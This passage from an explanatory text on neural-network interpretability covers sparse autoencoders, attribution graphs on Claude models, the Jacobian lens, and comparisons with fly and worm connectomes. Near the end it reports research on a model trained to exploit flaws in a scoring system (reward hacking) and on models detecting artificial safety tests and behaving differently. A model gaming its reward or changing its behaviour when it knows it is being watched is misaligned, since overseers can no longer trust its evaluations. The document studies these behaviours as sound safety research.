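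Several explanations of a network can all be true if they describe it at different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, we can identify any whole number below 60 from its remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5. Remainders of 2, 1 and 4 fit only 29. In one pizza network, a unit that responds strongly to a particular number also responds strongly to the numbers four places away, so its response narrows down the answer. Other groups of units have different spacings, and together they pick out one number. At this level the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, although they combine their inputs differently. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that there is no single correct way to divide up a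 network.

Distinguishing levels does not resolve every conflict, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level. But a better description can sometimes reconcile such explanations. The unit with activations of 0, 1 and 2 fits both AND and OR because it counts how many inputs are 1, and we can recover either gate from that count. For harder cases, Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about every output and every possible intervention, we don't need to choose between them to predict or control the network. But another test could still show that one is wrong if they agree only on the tests tried so far, as the table and the counting rule do on one-digit sums.

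## Partial explanations of large models

Researchers have run a version of the France and Spain test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released to the public in October 2024. The model continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt does not mention Texas. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's features for Texas and switched on features for California, it wrote "Sacramento" instead (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

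A network that had only memorized the sentence should not behave this way. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so a shortcut and a two-step inference both contribute to the answer. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in a network with six hidden units, but nobody can do that for a network this large. Researchers instead need a method that proposes an explanation, which they then have to test.

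### Rewriting activations as features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated subjects, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units. It can do this if each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations and these directions overlap, which is called superposition.

For example, a model can represent three concepts with two numbers. Concepts A, B and C could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their inner product with A's direction is 1, and with B's and C's it is −0.5, so setting negative numbers to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the inner products for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as few concepts are present at once.

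A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1. In the simplest version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using features, so the autoencoder learns to describe any particular activations with only a few features. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and label it.

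The penalty also makes the description less accurate. Suppose a concept has strength s and its direction does not overlap with any other. The best value f for its feature minimizes (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. The autoencoder therefore understates the strength of every concept and omits the weak ones. A smaller λ would recover more of them, but more features would be active at once and the description would be harder to read.

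As Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded even to pictures and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This result shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes the bridge from a description or what the network does with the feature at ordinary strength.

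An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. To explain a computation, we also need to know how one set of features produces the next. A transcoder helps with this by imitating a feed-forward layer. It receives the layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features along the way. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

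ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, for all layers k up to l

Here aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, Dₖₗ turns them into contributions to layer l, and ŷₗ is the estimate of what feed-forward layer l would have produced. Letting features contribute to several layers shortens the explanation when a network repeats the same step across layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. But merging them hid a later stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other. If the original network also has this stage, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the network works.

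The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the transcoder of a smaller, 18-layer model. Even in the smaller model, when Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, the most probable token stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. They excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

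### From features to an attribution graph

A replacement that often gives a different answer cannot explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including how much attention each position gives to the others. Keep these attention shares fixed from now on.
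2. Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output from the original layer's output, and add the difference back as an error term.
4. For each active feature, calculate how much it receives from every earlier feature, token and error term. Do the same for the logits of the most probable tokens.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, and group the remaining features that play similar roles.
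6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the results agree with the graph.

With the attention shares fixed, step 4 is addition. An earlier feature s with strength aₛ and a connection of weight wₛₜ to feature t contributes aₛwₛₜ to t's input, which is the sum of these contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from the Texas features, 2 from the features for capital cities and 1 from error terms. The graph then explains five-sixths of the feature's input, and we don't know what the remaining sixth represents.

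After step 3, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original model. The error terms would guarantee this match even if the transcoder had no features, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. That evidence has to come from how much of the graph runs through features and from the interventions in step 6.

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace them further back. The unexplained share also grows along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two successive steps, they account for only 64% of the whole path.

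Step 5 typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers simplified these graphs by hand to make the published diagrams, which have perhaps a dozen boxes.

### A rhyme prepared in advance

The classroom handout on TinyLlama attributed a sentence's coherence to the chaining of tokens and did not count it as evidence of a plan. Lindsey and colleagues looked for a plan in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

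The graph led back from "rabbit" to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written a word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to reach the end of the line before selecting a word that rhymed and made sense.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. The model then wrote a line that led up to "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and switched on a feature for "green" from a different poem. This made "green" more probable as the last word when they did it at the newline token, but had no effect at other positions.

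The prepared word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers switched on a prepared word and had the model rewrite the line, it often restructured the sentence to lead to that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" switched on, and a line about the path of a lone white rabbit with "rabbit" switched on.

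In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time. One line they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead, which suggests that the features represent some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

These experiments are good evidence that features at the newline can determine the end of the next line. It is less certain how often the model plans a rhyme when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may sometimes produce a rhyme without planning it.

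The statistics of poetry can explain why training would produce a network that prepares rhymes early. Poets write lines that lead up to their rhymes, so such a network will predict the middle of a line better. But no one could infer from the probability of "His" as the first word of the second line that features for "rabbit" were already active.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues, and later Lindsey and colleagues, also traced how the model answers "calc: 36+59=". Features on one path work with approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. Features on another path work only with the last digits. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

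Neither path produces the answer by itself. The approximate path gives 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximate path only has to be right to within about five. If it had produced 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by ten.

The feature for a 6 and a 9 works like one entry in a memorized addition table. The network needs such entries because of a restriction like the one that prevents a single unit from detecting exactly one 1. A feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers, say p(x) from the first and q(y) from the second, and it is active only if the total is above a threshold. These totals always satisfy

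[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

A feature's totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5. The network cannot go from the two numbers to a general feature for "the sum is 5" in one step, so it first uses features for particular pairs.

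Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the path for last digits but left the approximate path mostly unaffected. The model answered 98, as we would expect if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two paths are well supported, but there is less evidence for the details of how they combine.

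When asked how it got 95, the model output an explanation in which it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for this longer conversation and found the same approximate and last-digit features as before. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so there could be an undetected carrying step. But the interventions show that the parallel paths affect the answer, and the model's explanation omits them.

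This explanation also applies to text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A list of memorized sums would be a much weaker explanation, because it would give no reason to expect this result.

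### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement about prompts they selected themselves, not a measure of how much of the model they explained. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

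Some of the failures come from error terms. In one test, the user wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled letters, and the model refused. The graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what led to the refusal. The transcoder had presumably learned from few texts like this one. The method may therefore be least informative about unusual inputs, which often matter most for safety.

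Other failures come from fixing the attention shares. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why attention selected that word, which is the interesting part. When the model correctly chooses option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

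The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. The transcoder had split what looks like one step into many specialized versions, and larger transcoders split it further. Adding features reduces the error but can make the explanation longer and less general.

The labels are also sometimes wrong. Labels for two-digit addition are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as taking the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to mean any sum that ends in 5. They expect labels for less precise subjects, such as degrees of refusal, to be worse.

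The replacement can also reach the right activations by the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same small changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions give 1). The differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph may therefore correctly show which features matter and roughly how, but be unreliable about a long chain of steps.

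### Deciding where to break a line

Features may also be an awkward way to describe a quantity that changes gradually. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some text is wrapped at a fixed width, with a newline before any word that would make the line too long. Suppose the width is 50 characters, the current line has 44, and the next word is "rabbits". The word and the space before it need eight characters, but only six remain, so the next token should be a newline.

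The input does not show how many characters each token contains, just as it does not show the letters in "strawberry". The network has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that the activations for different character counts lie along a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies only a few dimensions. As the count rises, the activations move along the curve. Each feature responds to a limited range of counts, so a list of features describes the curve piece by piece. The researchers compare these features with place cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

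A winding curve in a few dimensions is a sensible compromise because it keeps neighbouring counts close together but still distinguishable. If the network represented the count as a single number from 0 to 100, 44 and 45 would differ by only 1% of the range and would be easy to confuse. If it gave each count its own dimension, it would need about a hundred dimensions, and 44 would be no closer to 45 than to 90.

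The network finds the room left on the line by comparing two positions on such curves, one for the current count and one for the line width. Attention heads, the separate parts into which each attention step is divided, rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with a circle, let each character be 3°, let c be the current count and w the width. Attention uses inner products, and after a head turns the count forward by d characters, the inner product is

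cos(3° × (w − c − d)).

This value is highest when d characters remain. With a width of 50, a count of 44 and d = 6, the value is cos 0°, or 1. With a count of 30, 20 characters remain and the value falls to cos 42°, or 0.74. Several heads with different values of d can together estimate how many characters remain. The method resembles the clock algorithm for modular addition, although the real curve is more complicated than a circle.

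The network then represents the room left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that do not, so the last step needs only a weighted sum and a threshold. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening in the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and compared them to visual illusions.

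The probability of the newline would not show any of this, because a short program that counted the characters directly could give the same probability.

The mechanism may differ between models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models and reports a result contrary to Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places newlines. It also describes cases where automatically generated feature descriptions fail.

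### Concepts that a model can put into words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, presents a quicker way to read some of a network's intermediate steps. The method identifies patterns in the activations that tend to make the model say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

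The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts with a derivative. If we change the vector at layer l slightly, the vectors at the final layer will change too, both at the same position and at later ones. The researchers calculated this effect for a thousand prompts and averaged it into one matrix for each layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying the activations hₗ by Jₗ and then applying the model's last steps gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would make the model more likely to output across many contexts. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

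The list often contains words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, before the model answers "8". The main test replaces one such word with another. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

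On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected new answer the most probable one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already include some of the direction for "8", so the researchers compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the network identifies the animal first and then the number of legs.

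They also tested whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same information. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They then split the resulting pattern into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it as expected on 28%, and on only 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the part the lens can express.

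The researchers also returned to line breaks. In one passage, Sonnet 4.5 broke the line in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties, the line break did not move. When they asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model apparently uses one form of the count to place the line break and another to answer questions about it. Something similar might explain the textbook account of 36 + 59, since a computation can affect the answer even when the model can't describe it.

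Suppressing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write, hurt some tasks much more than others. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep intermediate results in its activations.

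The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The part of the activations it can express accounts for at most 10% of their variance. When the researchers tried the same swap with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The results were worst for numbers.

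The lens also reveals steps without explaining how the network carries them out. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence about the order of the calculation, and the researchers confirmed that order with interventions. But it does not show how the network adds 4 and 17, which is the kind of question attribution graphs are meant to answer.

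The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a theory about which information in the brain is available for reasoning and report. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. The paper takes no position on whether language models have subjective experience, and its evidence about intermediate steps does not depend on whether they do.

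### Detecting a behaviour without explaining it

For some purposes, people may not need to know the steps of a model's computation. For example, to detect whether a user has harmful intentions, researchers can fit a logistic regression, called a linear probe, to activations from harmful and harmless requests. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not how the network computed it or whether the network uses it.

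In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to use sparse autoencoders to build detectors that would still work on kinds of request missing from the training examples. Linear probes did this well, but probes that used only a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse. The team had invested heavily in autoencoders and decided to make further research on them a lower priority.

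The result is evidence against the hope that autoencoders would list a model's concepts completely enough for researchers to find the important ones. If a simple probe can detect harmful intent in the activations more reliably than a handful of features can, the features have either lost some of the information or divided it in a way that makes it hard to recover from a few of them. The result does not show that the features are imaginary, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the rhyme features passed causal tests.

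In December 2025, the team described a broader change of direction, from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible to working on specific problems in making AI safe. It now prefers to try simple methods first and to judge its progress by measurable results on practical tasks. This decision about what research is worth doing does not prove that a fuller explanation is impossible, but it comes from a group that had good reasons to want the ambitious approach to work.

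Anthropic also uses the Jacobian lens in safety tests, where it has sometimes shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model had detected that a scenario was artificial. Suppressing these words could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Auditors can use this method to find out that a model has detected a test, and to change its behaviour, without knowing how the network detected it.

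A causal graph can still reveal things that a detector would miss. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of them when the chat format was removed. The model often added an unrequested verse about the task after a poem, because the scoring system supposedly rated such verses highly. Suppressing the features related to the flaws reduced the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%.

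The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, another answer that the scoring system was supposed to favour. The graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features, through connections that did not involve the scoring system. Training had apparently turned this recommendation into a separate habit. A detector would have suggested the same cause as before, because the features for the flaws were active here too. Suppressing those features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

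## What is known of brains, and how it compares

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, they could run the prompt with and without the change, knowing that nothing else differed. Neuroscientists can't run a living brain twice from the same starting point. Differences like this are the best reason to think that researchers can explain language models but not brains. Guest and colleagues, who object to claims that machines are mysterious, leave open whether minds are.

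### What researchers can read and change

Anyone who has a language model's weights can read every number in it, change any of them, and repeat a run as often as they like. They can also make many copies and test a different change on each. The model doesn't tire or learn from these tests.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A Neuropixels probe, a thin electrode that many laboratories use in animals, records from 384 sites at once and may pick up a few hundred neurons. Microscopes can film many thousands of neurons carrying a protein that glows when they are active, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, wrote that most neural datasets covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. The largest datasets are now much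 bigger but still cover only a tiny fraction of a mammal's brain.

Neuroscientists can also change what neurons do. In optogenetics, they breed animals in which chosen neurons respond to light, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. In flies, they can often target a single type of cell. This is a good causal test, much like suppressing a feature in Claude. But neuroscientists have to repeat the test on several animals, which differ in their wiring, their hunger and what they have learned.

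### Wiring diagrams of a worm, a fly and part of a mouse

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons and roughly 10,000 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. A year earlier, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used reconstructed wiring, and killed single neurons with a laser, to work out which cells make the worm back away when touched on the head.

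The worm's wiring diagram has been much less useful for predicting activity. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that the wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads from one neuron to others. The diagram also leaves out the chemical signals that neurons send to cells they have no synapse with. Like ARC's network with 432 weights, the worm's nervous system is small enough to draw in full, but nobody can fully explain it.

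Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). They reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from electron microscope images of one female fruit fly. Software traced the neurons, and researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The team then followed paths from light sensors on the fly's head to neurons that control movement. The arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory connections along these paths suggested how the circuit might work, but the images could not confirm it because they do not show how each neuron responds to its inputs.

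Fly brains differ from one another, unlike copies of a language model. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, a companion study, compared this brain with a large part of another fly's. Strong connections were mostly the same, but the number of synapses in a given connection varied surprisingly, even within one animal. One brain had almost twice as many cells of one type that flies need for learning and memory. A general explanation of the fly brain therefore has to leave out many details of any particular fly's brain.

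The third diagram combines wiring with activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons, roughly a thousandth of those in a mouse's brain, while the mouse watched videos. Researchers in related studies found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, and trained an artificial neural network that predicted the neurons' responses to new videos.

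The tendency of similar neurons to connect is a useful rule, but it doesn't give an algorithm for seeing. The cube also cuts off many of its neurons' connections to the rest of the brain. This is like having a few layers of a language model without the layers before and after them.

### Running a fly's brain on a computer

Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each neuron i has a voltage vᵢ and an input gᵢ, which change as follows:

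dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / 20 ms

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / 5 ms

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, gᵢ rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from that neuron to neuron i if that neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. In these equations, a jump in g raises the voltage by at most 16% of the jump, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to raise the voltage the 7 millivolts from rest to firing. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

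The simulation involves no training. Shiu and colleagues were free to choose only one number, the 0.275, and took the rest from the diagram and earlier measurements. When they made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, became active in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it became active in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on this fly's particular wiring.

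The researchers then tested predictions on living flies. The simulation predicted that activating 11 of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of the 11 did. Four of the other 95 did too. Because only 14 of the 106 types caused extension, always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, so the 10 correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy of 95%. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% were right, or 84% excluding these 106.

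In the simulation, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding on weak sugar but could not stop feeding on strong sugar, and experiments on flies confirmed both results. This prediction contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

Simulated neurons stay silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. This probably explains why the simulation missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. The simulation also failed for a type called Usnea, which appears to use chemical signals that the simulation omits. It also ignores the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate.

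Running the simulation recomputes the activity of a much simplified brain. In it, 455 neurons responded to a strong sugar signal, which explains little. Shiu and colleagues got closer to an explanation by switching simulated neurons on and off individually. They found 47 that responded to sugar and could trigger the feeding movement, including 14 that the movement also depended on.

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this simulation to a virtual body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the simulated brain responds, and a handful of its neurons steer the body. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn the signals from those neurons into leg movements.

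This was an announcement, not a published scientific result. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's larger claim. In its own, more modest account, Eon Systems says that the team combined existing components and set the links between brain and body partly by hand, and that vision is so far "somewhat decorative". The company also warns against treating the work as proof that wiring is enough to produce all of a fly's behaviour.

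Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington responded with what they called a digital sphinx. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train a network between them, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes. The fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. The added network had presumably learned to control the walking, much as Sutter and colleagues could use flexible maps to "find" an algorithm in untrained language models.

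Their preprint's warning about lifelike behaviour is fair, but it applies less directly to Eon's fly than The Transmitter suggests. According to the article, Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes links set by hand and walking programs trained by imitation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the wiring contributes until Eon publishes the details or repeats its demonstration with shuffled connections. The 2024 study included a control with shuffled connections for the feeding circuit, so the criticism does not undermine it.

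### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording wanted to know what neuroscientists could learn if they had complete data. They chose a processor that people already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The reconstruction was good enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording could record every voltage while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

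Engineering students learn a good explanation of how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether those methods would lead to this explanation.

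| Method | What it found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors were necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs such as adding, which have no special connection with that game |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors strongly preferred certain brightnesses | None of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting brightness |
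| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results | In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This does not show how the chip carries out an instruction |

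Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A researcher who looked only at the transistors needed for a single game might wrongly conclude that one of them was specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many functions at once, which makes it hard to tell what any one transistor contributes. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also note that their method for reducing the activity to patterns could detect only linear relationships and ignored the chip's hierarchy of parts. The complete wiring diagram let them recompute everything the chip did, but they could not get from that record to the textbook explanation with the methods they used.

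This lesson partly carries over to language models. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of these methods from neuroscience or reinvented them, according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*. The essay warns that an intervention can make a group of units look responsible for a function they don't perform, and that a simplified description can fit a network's behaviour on familiar data but fail on new data.

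Jonas and Kording deliberately studied the chip using only methods that neuroscientists were using on brains. They did not write simple test programs for it, partly because nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. Interpretability researchers routinely choose simple inputs for a model, such as the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They can also replace one activation pattern with another instead of only removing parts. Nanda and colleagues used the weights, a simple task and precise interventions to recover an algorithm that no one had designed. The chip study is therefore good evidence that complete data is not enough, but weak evidence that researchers with complete access will fail.

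In another respect, the chip should have been easier to explain than a language model. Engineers had divided it into parts with separate jobs, so a neat description of it existed, but nobody knows whether one exists for a trained network.

### Circuits that neuroscientists understand well

Some parts of brains are better understood than most of what happens inside a language model. One example is the circuit that makes a fly wipe its antennae with its front legs when something disturbs them. Sensory neurons at the base of the antennae activate two types of neuron in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2. These activate two more types, aDN1 and aDN2, which send signals towards the legs. Activating any of the four types makes a fly groom its antennae, and blocking aBN1 or aBN2 interferes with grooming.

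Shiu and colleagues used this circuit to check their simulation. Of the simulated neurons that responded most to the antennal signal, only three besides aDN1 itself reduced aDN1's activity by more than a fifth when silenced. All three belonged to the types that earlier experiments had identified. The simulation also predicted that one group of sensory neurons would activate aBN1 strongly and another would not, although the two groups have similar numbers of synapses with it (103 and 78). Recordings in flies confirmed this difference. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the simulation removed the difference, but nobody had yet tried this in flies.

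The control of eye position comes closer to an algorithmic explanation. After the eyes move, something has to keep them pointing in the new direction. Neuroscientists think that a group of neurons does this by exciting one another. In a simplified version, let r be the group's activity and w the strength of its feedback:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + input

When the input stops, the activity fades over roughly τ / (1 − w). If τ is a tenth of a second and there is no feedback (w = 0), the eyes start to drift back almost at once. With w = 0.9, they hold their position for about a second, and with w = 1 the activity does not fade at all. The network can then stay at any level in a continuous range, and neuroscientists call this set of stable states a line attractor. This account is much shorter than a list of synapses, and it predicts that weakening the feedback will make the eyes drift.

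Neuroscientists have some advantages in cases like these. They know what the behaviour is for, and they can find the same cell types in many animals, so laboratories can build on one another's results for decades. Lindsey and colleagues found their features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other researchers would have to find the counterparts in a new model. But keeping an eye still is much simpler than naming a state capital, and nobody can trace from neuron to neuron how a person names one.

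### Whether brains predict the next word

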